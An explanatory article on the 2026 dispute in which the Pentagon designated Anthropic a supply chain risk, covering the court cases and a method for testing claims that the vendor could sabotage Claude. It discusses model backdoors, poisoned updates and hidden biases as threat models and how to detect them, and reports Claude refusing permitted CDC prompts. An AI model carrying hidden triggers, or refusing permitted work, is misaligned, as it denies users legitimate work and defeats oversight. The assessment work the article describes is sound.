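# Verifying government claims that an AI vendor could sabotage defence systems

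## The allegation and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense claimed that one such supplier, Anthropic, which trains the AI model Claude, could disable its product, change how it behaves, or corrupt the military systems built on it. The department, also known as the Pentagon and now calling itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. As of September 2026 no other American company had received the label, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online archive of court cases. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which reached opposite results on parallel designations.

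Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in the risk memorandum behind the designation that Anthropic could attempt to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. A clean record does not refute this allegation, because it is about what Anthropic could do in the future. Sabotage would require some way to do the damage, either remotely after delivery or by building something into the product beforehand, and someone at the company willing to do it. Engineers can test whether the means exist, but the evidence about willingness is mostly correspondence, conduct and incentives.

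Outsiders are badly placed to judge the allegation or the dispute. Some of the evidence is secret, because the military runs these models partly on classified networks and does not publish its prompts. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company cannot view the department's prompts. The department can observe the model at work but did not take part in training it. Anthropic first saw the papers supporting its designation after it had gone to court.

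Anthropic also has a financial interest in the dispute. It told the same court that it stood to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. On 19 November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so anything it says about the designation now also bears on its share price. The Pentagon may have an interest as well, because it was negotiating a contract with Anthropic when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the designation and presented it as the consequence of refusing his terms. That is a reason to check the allegation, but it doesn't show that the allegation is false.

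### What the supplier hands over

Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It turns the text it is given (the prompt) into numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The calculations depend on the model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model and are set by training rather than by hand. Training first adjusts the weights over a vast body of text to improve the predictions, and later rounds adjust them again so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. Given access to other software, a model like Claude can also carry out tasks without a user directing each step.

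Michael's memorandum called Claude a "black box" for the department, which in one sense is true of every large language model. A reviewer can search the source code of ordinary software for a line that shuts it down, but a model's behaviour is spread across its numerical weights, and hardly anyone can tell from looking at them how it will respond to a given prompt.

A deployed model is a fixed set of weights that runs on the computers of a customer or its contractor and does not learn from use. To change it, the supplier trains a new model and somebody installs that in place of the old one. The Pentagon used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Installations can differ in whether the supplier keeps any access to the running system.

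A usage policy is the set of contract terms on what a customer may do with the model. The policy alone does not prevent a customer from breaking it, and the model would keep running if one did. A trained-in refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the model's weights, to decline certain tasks whatever the contract permits. The two are easily confused because a supplier may forbid a use in the contract and also train the model to decline it. The two courts described the relation between usage policies and trained-in refusals differently.

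Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how it differs from the commercial Claude, which has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. Claude Gov's usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In court, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about how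 Claude Gov behaves.

### The terms each side wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a later filing by Anthropic, dates the demand to September. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services, not just Anthropic's, include an "any lawful use" clause.

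Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. The company also told the court that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

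The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he was right, the two sides were fairly close on what the military would do with Claude but far apart on who should have the final say. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) made the government's case that the military cannot plan around a critical system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief on the government's side. Michael gave the most concrete example, declaring in the litigation that at a meeting on 4 December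 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is what they proposed, an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere with an operation. Amodei said on 26 February that the company had not objected to particular military operations and that military decisions belong to the department. A limit written openly into a contract also gives the customer the chance to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

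### The dispute by date

Entries up to 27 August 2026 follow the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California unless they name another source.

- 2024: US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives this year for the Pentagon as well. Anthropic's own filing gives March 2025, which is when the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov began.
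- July 2025: The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", and months of negotiation followed.
- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
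- 26 February: Amodei refused in public.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- 3 to 5 March: Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252") and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("Section 4713"). Anthropic received a notice under each statute on 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA. A day later the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.
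- 9 March: Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans in the federal trial court in San Francisco, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the archive's entry on the Washington case.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, which put the appeal on hold.
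- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. It did agree to move quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.
- 27 August: Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the Section 3252 designation.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.
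- 5 October: BBC News reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, before the same three judges or the full court, as The Vanguard USA reported.
- 18 November: The government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The rehearing petition appears to be undecided, and the Ninth Circuit case was open in October. The two outcomes can both stand because they concern different statutes. For now, Anthropic is free of one designation and subject to the other. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the remaining designation is enough for the government to continue requiring contractors to keep Claude out of their federal work.

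It is less clear how completely the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. On 20 November, the television channel CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using the model at all. He answered that it was not using it for war activities, supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. This comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a secondhand account of the interview. In that account, Michael said the label still applied because Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two restrictions in the California judgment. He did not mention disabling or altering anything. Someone could check his description of the terms by reading the contract, without examining the model.

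### The order of work

"Could sabotage" covers several different acts, and the evidence that would settle a claim about one may have no bearing on another. An assessor therefore starts by splitting the allegation into separate, falsifiable claims.

The assessor examines the documents next, since they take little effort to check and show what the government knew when it made the claim and what the supplier had promised. The assessor then traces every technical route by which the supplier could see, change or stop the deployed model. If there is none, the supplier has no kill switch (a means of disabling the system remotely), and the remaining question is whether it built something into the model before delivery. That could be an undisclosed refusal trained into the model, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input.

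Behavioural testing looks for signs of sabotage by examining only the model's outputs. Weight inspection also examines the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. It usually needs more help from the supplier, as does checking provenance, the documented history of the model from its training data to the delivered file. Earlier inspections of other suppliers give some idea of how much such checks tend to find. The last question is the standard of proof, which covers who decides and how likely sabotage has to be before a government may act on the risk.

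## Splitting the allegation into claims that can be checked

The claim that Anthropic could sabotage military systems raises three questions that each need a different kind of evidence: whether the company could do it, whether it would, and whether it already has.

Whether a supplier could sabotage a defence system is a technical question. Engineers can examine the network connections, the user accounts and the model without judging the supplier's character. If they establish that a particular act is impossible, that part of the allegation fails.

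Judging whether the supplier would commit sabotage means predicting how people will behave. The evidence is what its leaders have said and done, what they stand to gain or lose, and whether they have an easier way to get what they want. Such evidence can make sabotage look more or less likely but can rarely prove it or rule it out. Much of what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted from Michael's memorandum is evidence of this kind. Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. His reasons were that Anthropic had insisted on its contract terms, asserted a role in approving operations, turned hostile in the press and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. These reasons all concern Anthropic's attitude and would not give it any new technical means of sabotage.

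Logs, incident reports and forensic work can show whether the supplier has already sabotaged a system. The two sides barely disagree on this question. The court found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with operations or planned to. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any. The government's court filing of 17 March described its concern as one about "potential future conduct", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Proof of past sabotage would also have settled the other two questions, which remain open without it.

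That puts a lot of weight on the evidence about willingness. The only item of that evidence that concerns a real mission is the question an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a company that supplies the department with operational software. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, told Judge Lin that the executive had queried whether it was right to use the technology in that operation, and that the details were unsuitable for the public record. Harlow took the question as a sign of a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model. Lin later noted that the government's papers did not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the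 department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, and would be unlikely to start with a public stand on principle. This is persuasive if the suspect is a hidden enemy, but less so if it is what Harlow described, a company with sincere principles that loses the argument and quietly builds them into its product anyway. But Anthropic could have kept its principles more easily by ceasing to supply the department, and it had offered to help with the handover.

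### The wording of the memorandum

The risk Michael put first was that Anthropic could make its software stop working. Someone at the company could do this remotely, by sending a command to the running system or switching off a server it relies on. Or Anthropic could train the model in advance to stop giving useful answers on some signal, such as a date or a place name. Only the remote method needs supplier access. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the D.C. Circuit it had no kill switch for deployed models. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

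Michael also wrote that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of operations if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. This would be harder than switching the model off, because Anthropic would have to replace the weights, or change the software and standing instructions around them, while the customer was using the system. It would also have to learn in time that the military had crossed a red line. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, though an executive might hear from a contractor or a newspaper how the model was being used.

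In its filing of 17 March, the government wrote that Anthropic could alter its model "either before or during" operations. Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* quoted the same passage, along with the government's doubt that the company was a "trusted partner". Tampering beforehand needs no live access to the system, because the delivered model would already contain the change. A week later, Michael's next declaration dealt only with the risk in updates, and by the summer the government was calling the threat "model poisoning". Lin took the change of argument as a sign of pretext, but a poisoned update could be possible whatever the government's motives were. An assessor can therefore drop the abandoned claim about tampering during operations and test the claim about updates.

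Harlow made the strongest case for that remaining claim at the July hearing. He argued that the department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but cannot do that with an advanced AI model. He added that the department needs the latest models, and that each new one gives the supplier another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. Lin asked why drones were any different, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct component in any shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect in the same way. He had a point about inspection, but it applies to every supplier's models, and Lin found that the government had conceded this. The memorandum also warned of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification". The department decides when to install a new version, so a harmful change could go undetected but is unlikely to be installed without the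 department's approval.

"Drift" usually means that a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training data was collected, but Michael used the word for the possibility that Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Nobody disputed in court that Claude stays the same once installed. A weaker version of the claim is still reasonable. A later model may do some tasks worse than the one it replaces, and an old model has no information about a weapon that entered service after its training. Neither problem would be a sign of ill will, and the department could detect both by running a regularly refreshed set of tasks on each version.

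Michael wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. "Hostile" is a claim about the vendor's willingness, and "controlled" is a claim about its access. A bias is a consistent tendency in a model's answers, such as rating one kind of target as less threatening than it is. Testers can measure a bias over many prompts, but they can't tell from the measurement whether anyone intended it. "Backdoor" could mean a hidden route into the network, which a network inspection might find, or hidden behaviour in the model, which ordinary tests will miss unless they include the trigger. Lin read the memorandum as relying on the network kind and found nothing in the government's papers about the technical means.

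The alleged "approval role in the operational decision chain" concerns what people said in a negotiation. Investigators can settle it from meeting notes, draft clauses and testimony, without examining the model. Michael later traced it to the December 2025 meeting at which, on his account, Anthropic wanted the department to call for exceptions to the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also called the company's contract terms an "operational veto", but a purely contractual veto would have worked only if the department kept to the terms or a contractor refused to break them.

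### Refusals and withdrawal

Two other complaints often get mixed in with the sabotage allegation. One is that Claude's training makes it decline military work. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quoted a CNBC interview in which Michael objected to a "policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution, Anthropic's ethics and safety rules for Claude. He said the result could be "ineffective weapons" and ineffective body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Semafor quoted him as saying he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with the model, though Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets.

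Michael treated a refusal and bad work as the same problem. An engineer notices a refusal at once and can turn to another tool. A model that seemed to cooperate while designing weaker armour would be much more dangerous, and would be sabotage in the plain sense if the supplier had intended it. Evidence that Claude declines some requests does not show that it spoils others. Testers could check for this by giving Claude design problems with known good answers and comparing its results with those of other models.

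Claude is trained to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit's majority noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges counted this as manipulating the product, according to The National Law Review. An assessor needs to know which tasks a given version refuses and whether the supplier disclosed them. Harlow cited the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of a restriction blocking a permitted use. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

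The other complaint is that Anthropic might withdraw, which involves no tampering. A supplier can decline to renew a contract, stop delivering new versions or stop providing support. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they risked losing access. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported that by the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, the government was arguing that the company might cut off access at any time because of its views on AI safety. If Anthropic has no kill switch, an installed model would keep working after a withdrawal, and the military would lose only the next one. That loss could still do harm if, as Judge Gregory Katsas remarked, AI in three months' time would be totally different from the AI of today.

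The department can judge its exposure by reading the notice and transition terms in its contracts and testing a substitute. Michael himself told CBS News in February that no company would remove software the department was using until it had an alternative, so he seems to have thought the department could prevent an abrupt exit. Excluding a supplier also causes some of the same disruption as losing one. Scientific American predicted that Pentagon staff would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

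### What would settle each claim

| Claim | What would have to be true | Evidence for | Evidence against | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | The supplier can send commands to the running system, or the system relies on the supplier's servers | A working remote login, or a licence check that needs the supplier's reply | The system keeps running with every outside connection cut | Yes, by inspecting and disconnecting the system |
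| Altering the model during operations | The supplier can change the weights or the surrounding software, and learns of the use in time | A route for remote changes, or files that change without the customer's approval | Files stay identical, and only the customer's staff can install new ones | Yes, on the customer's own system |
| Drift | The running model changes with new data, or a later version performs worse | Falling scores on a fixed set of tasks | Steady scores from version to version | Yes, for versions already delivered |
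| Hidden bias | The supplier trained in a lean and concealed it | A steady lean across matched prompts, with training records that reveal the purpose | No lean on the tasks that matter to the customer | Partly: outputs reveal a lean but not its purpose |
| Backdoor in the model | Training tied a harmful behaviour to a trigger | A tester finds the trigger and reproduces the behaviour | Thorough searches of outputs and weights find nothing | Partly: a find proves it, but a failed search doesn't rule it out |
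| Approval role | The supplier asked for a say over particular operations | Draft clauses, meeting notes or testimony to that effect | Drafts with general usage limits only | Yes, from documents and witnesses |
| Undisclosed trained-in refusal | The model declines permitted tasks, and the supplier has not disclosed this | Repeated refusals of tasks that the contract allows | The model completes those tasks under realistic conditions | Largely, for the tasks tried |
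| Withdrawal of supply or support | The supplier can leave before the customer has a substitute | Short notice periods, threats to leave, no working alternative | A long handover period and a substitute that works | The exposure, yes; the supplier's future decision, no |

### Four causes of the same bad answer

Suppose Claude summarises a batch of intercepted messages and leaves out the one that warns of an ambush. The officer reading the summary would see the same gap whatever the cause. Anthropic might have deliberately trained Claude to do that. An outside attacker might have planted misleading text in the training data, altered the model file on its way to the customer, or hidden an instruction in one of the messages. Training might have unintentionally left the model with a habit of skipping violent material. Or the model might simply have made a mistake in a long document.

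Repeating the task with small changes helps to distinguish these causes. An ordinary error tends to come and go, while an unintended habit should recur with similar material, including for other customers using the same version. If an attacker hid an instruction in a message, the fault disappears when the tester removes that message. An altered file will not match the supplier's copy. Deliberate training by the supplier is much harder to distinguish from an attacker's corruption of the training data, because both leave the behaviour in the weights. To separate those two, or to identify an employee acting against the company's wishes, investigators would need records of how the supplier made the model or testimony from the people who made it. A skilled saboteur would also try to make the result look like an error, so some cases will remain unresolved.

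Michael's memorandum did not separate these causes. To support a claim about what Anthropic might do, he wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", but that is a reason to worry about outside attackers and applies to any supplier. Lin accepted that large language models can diverge from their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer in May to forget about the kill switch, because the department still faced an unpredictable model.

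Anthropic can hardly dispute that, since its case for the two limits rests partly on Claude's unreliability. The company argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. If the supplier cannot fully predict its own model, the military has good reason to be careful with it. But that unpredictability also makes a bad answer from Claude weak evidence that Anthropic intended it.

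### Open restrictions and hidden ones

Lin distinguished usage restrictions from sabotage in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), writing that Anthropic's "forthright insistence on usage restrictions" gave no legitimate basis to infer that it might become a saboteur. A customer can plan around an open restriction but would go on relying on a product that the supplier had secretly weakened.

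It may not matter much to a commander whether a refusal comes from a published rule or a hidden trigger. If Claude declines to process a list of targets in the middle of an operation, the list goes unprocessed either way. The D.C. Circuit's majority also looked at the effect. ETV Bharat reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

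The two cases look the same when the tool fails, but an officer who knew about the limit beforehand could have had another tool ready. That depends on how precisely the supplier describes the limit. An analyst can't tell from a ban on mass surveillance of Americans which queries the model will decline, and the limits may change. In May, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. The department could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a list of known refusals with every new version and testing the list against its own tasks. A listed refusal would then be a known gap in the equipment, and the supplier would have to explain any unlisted one.

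## Checking the documents

Documents can show where officials got the information behind their claims and whether they had a specific method of sabotage in mind. Engineers can use this to decide what to look for, though the documents can't show that a model is safe.

When a company challenges a US agency's decision in court, the agency normally has to produce the administrative record, the documents it says it based the decision on. The record for Anthropic's Section 3252 designation has more than 1,500 pages, but much of it is emails, press coverage and other agencies' messages about dropping Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still called it slim, because the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum.

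### What to ask for, in order

An assessor should start with the accuser's reasoning, then read documents written for other purposes, and finish with the evidence that is most partisan or hardest to obtain.

1. The risk assessment, with its sources, shows what danger the officials had in mind and whether they had evidence or only a suspicion. A useful one names a technical route that an engineer can check.
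2. The dates of the assessment, its drafts and the decision show which came first. An assessment written after the decision may be correct, but it wasn't the basis for it.
3. Records of the required consultations show whether anyone without a stake in the outcome looked at the question.
4. A written comparison of alternatives shows whether the officials had worked out what the danger was, since a lesser measure helps against some kinds of sabotage and not others.
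5. Contracts and usage policies settle what the supplier prohibited, who may install a new version and how much notice either side must give. Where a contractor runs the model, its agreement with the supplier matters too.
6. Security clearances and cloud authorisations show what earlier inspectors examined and concluded.
7. Incident reports can establish what a model or a person did, if a witness wrote them at the time.
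8. Correspondence shows how the two sides described their dispute before either had a lawsuit to win.
9. Sworn declarations commit a named person to an account, with penalties for lying. Lawyers usually help to write them once a case has begun.
10. Classified intelligence could prove hostile intent outright, but few people may read it, and the other papers tell those readers what to look for.

### A memorandum later than the decision

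Trump and Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic on Friday 27 February. Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth's formal designation the Tuesday. The memorandum came after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged in California. The only supporting document from before the announcements is a preliminary due diligence report by an outside firm, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth threatened the designation. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael later described. At the July hearing, according to Parloff, she said the record seemed to contain nothing from 27 February or earlier about whether Anthropic posed a threat. When Harlow pointed to the department's documents, Lin asked how she could know that the president had seen them, and Harlow told her to judge the president's post on its face.

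Officials may have discussed a danger for weeks and written it down only when the formal process required it, so late paperwork does not prove that they invented it. The government argued that a secretary may favour an outcome before that process starts, and cited the Supreme Court case *Biden v. Texas*. Lin replied that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider its decision, while Michael's memorandum followed Hegseth's order by one business day. The government's case would have been much stronger with even one Pentagon email expressing worry about sabotage from before the public quarrel, but Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before Hegseth's threat.

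The government cited an article from The Information, a technology news site, that can't have influenced the designation. The government's own index dates the article 4 March, and the designation was made on 3 March. The site published what it said was a message from Amodei to his staff on 27 February, in which he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying. The message is still some evidence of how Amodei felt about the department, although he wrote it hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company.

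For an assessor, the gaps in the memorandum matter more than its date. Neither Michael nor anyone else in the record gave a technical account of the backdoors he warned about. Nobody discussed the department's own tests of each new model, or why those tests would miss drift or a hidden bias. Even a late memorandum could have named a mechanism for engineers to check. Without one, they have to test for every kind of sabotage they can think of.

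Judge Karen Henderson looked for evidence of malice in the same memorandum and told the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May that "for the life of me" she could not see any, Axios reported. She later dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Section 4713 designation in the restrictions trained into Claude, refusals that government users had encountered, and a dispute about a military operation, according to the opinion archived by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

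### Who assessed the risk, and what else they considered

The Pentagon's rules for Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one, although his post is in research and engineering and he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He explained in a declaration that reorganisations in 2025 had moved risk assessments of AI suppliers to his office, which had the expertise. This arrangement is sensible for judging a model but poor for judging whether a company's leaders would turn to sabotage, because intelligence officers know more about that and a negotiator has a stake in the answer.

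The two officials who recommended the designation wrote that they had relied on a risk analysis from the department's chief information officer, who was one of the two. But the analysis they attached was Michael's. An assessor should ask whether there is a separate analysis from the chief information officer.

Nobody put the technical claims to Anthropic beforehand. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, states that the company received the determination behind the Section 4713 notice on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Officials may have good reason not to warn a suspected saboteur, but a reply can correct mistakes. Lin concluded that the department's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could readily have cleared up. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the notice was prompt and the later chance to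 respond was fair.

Section 3252 also required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He made the determination, but his six identical letters to congressional committees contained no discussion of alternatives. Michael later declared, without elaborating, that the department had considered the question. As a less intrusive measure, the department could have stopped installing new versions, tested each one more thoroughly, or ended its use of Claude under ordinary contract rules with the help that Anthropic had offered.

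The government answered that ordinary rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael never raised this problem in the memorandum and that contractors already face limits on hiring companies the government has excluded. But the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and contractors might well argue that Claude is one. The government may therefore have had a stronger argument than the one it made in its papers.

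### Clearances and authorisations

The Pentagon had already examined Anthropic at length. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets the department's contractors, granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, allowing it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, authorised Claude through FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services. The authorisation covered FedRAMP's High level and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's usage policy contained its two limits throughout this period.

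This vetting did not look for sabotage in the model. A facility clearance review mainly examines who owns and runs a company and whether it can keep secrets. A cloud authorisation concerns the security of the service that hosts the model, and the levels Claude reached cover unclassified and controlled unclassified information, not classified networks. Both also rest on past evidence, and a company that was trustworthy in 2025 could have new managers or a new grievance a year later.

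The clearance is still useful as a baseline, because the accuser should be able to say what has changed since. Harlow argued at the July hearing that the department had known Anthropic's views on safety and worked with it anyway, so something more than those views must have changed its mind. The changes Michael listed were all in Anthropic's attitude. An assessor should ask the vetting agency whether it reopened Anthropic's file in early 2026, since officials who feared sabotage had good reason to alert it. Harlow also mentioned that Michael had questions about how classified details were being safeguarded. If a breach prompted those questions, someone should have filed a report.

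### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Both sides agree that the commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Harlow told Lin that the department feared similar refusals when the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. Anthropic says it dealt with the problem, which one of its emails from the contract negotiations described as "almost resolved". The two sides disagree about whether Claude Gov would refuse prompts in the same way.

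Whether the incident could recur on Claude Gov depends on which safeguard blocked the prompts. If the commercial model's real-time safeguards blocked them, the incident could not recur in that form, because Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene. If the model itself refused, Claude Gov could refuse too, unless Anthropic had trained it differently. An incident report with the prompts, the model version and the exact response would probably show which safeguard was responsible, and a tester could then give the same prompts to Claude Gov. Lin's order cites only emails and declarations about the incident.

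The D.C. Circuit's majority gave refusals of this kind more weight, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objected that Anthropic had later resolved the issues. A later fix is of limited help to an officer who meets a new refusal in the middle of an operation. The refusals are good evidence that a supplier's safeguards can block legitimate government work, but no evidence that Anthropic meant to block it. Nothing was concealed, because the users could see that Claude had declined.

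### The question about an operation

The other incident is even less well documented. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned a use of its technology that the company's contract with a prime contractor clearly permitted. His declaration of 17 March made a narrower claim, that one executive had put the question to a software contractor. Harlow added in July that the question alone had worried the prime contractor too. Lin suggested that the executive might simply have been asking whether using Claude in that situation was a good idea. Harlow said the record ruled this out, but Lin found in her order that it did not.

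Mongan was willing to assume that the executive had asked the question. He argued that one remark to a third party did not make Anthropic an adversary, and that the company had assured Hegseth in person that it had no interest in interfering. The D.C. Circuit's majority described a larger dispute, over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority said the dispute had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. If the two sides did argue over the contract, there should be letters or emails about it.

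Michael's account is second-hand at best. An assessor should interview the executive and the contractor's staff separately, and ask for anything the contractor wrote down at the time. The contractor presumably wants to keep the Pentagon's business, so it isn't neutral, but it is the only party besides Anthropic that heard the question. A careful supplier would be expected to ask about reliability, whereas a moral objection would support the government's portrayal of Anthropic as a company that judges individual missions, and would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to one.

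The incident helps the government on one point, because it suggests that news of a mission can reach Anthropic's executives while the mission is still going on. A saboteur who wanted to act at a particular moment would need such news and a way to act on it.

### What the government did before and after

An official who believes that a supplier may sabotage its product will usually act on that belief, so an assessor should compare the accusation with the accuser's conduct. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said nothing about its models being insecure or compromised. His ultimatum at the same meeting included the Defense Production Act as an alternative to the designation. Forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the armed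 forces would be reckless even if its product were essential, which suggests that Hegseth did not fear sabotage that day.

On the morning of 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Lin thought this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Michael's memorandum traced much of the danger to Anthropic's contract terms, so he may have believed that better terms would remove it. But the government abandoned that explanation in court when it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

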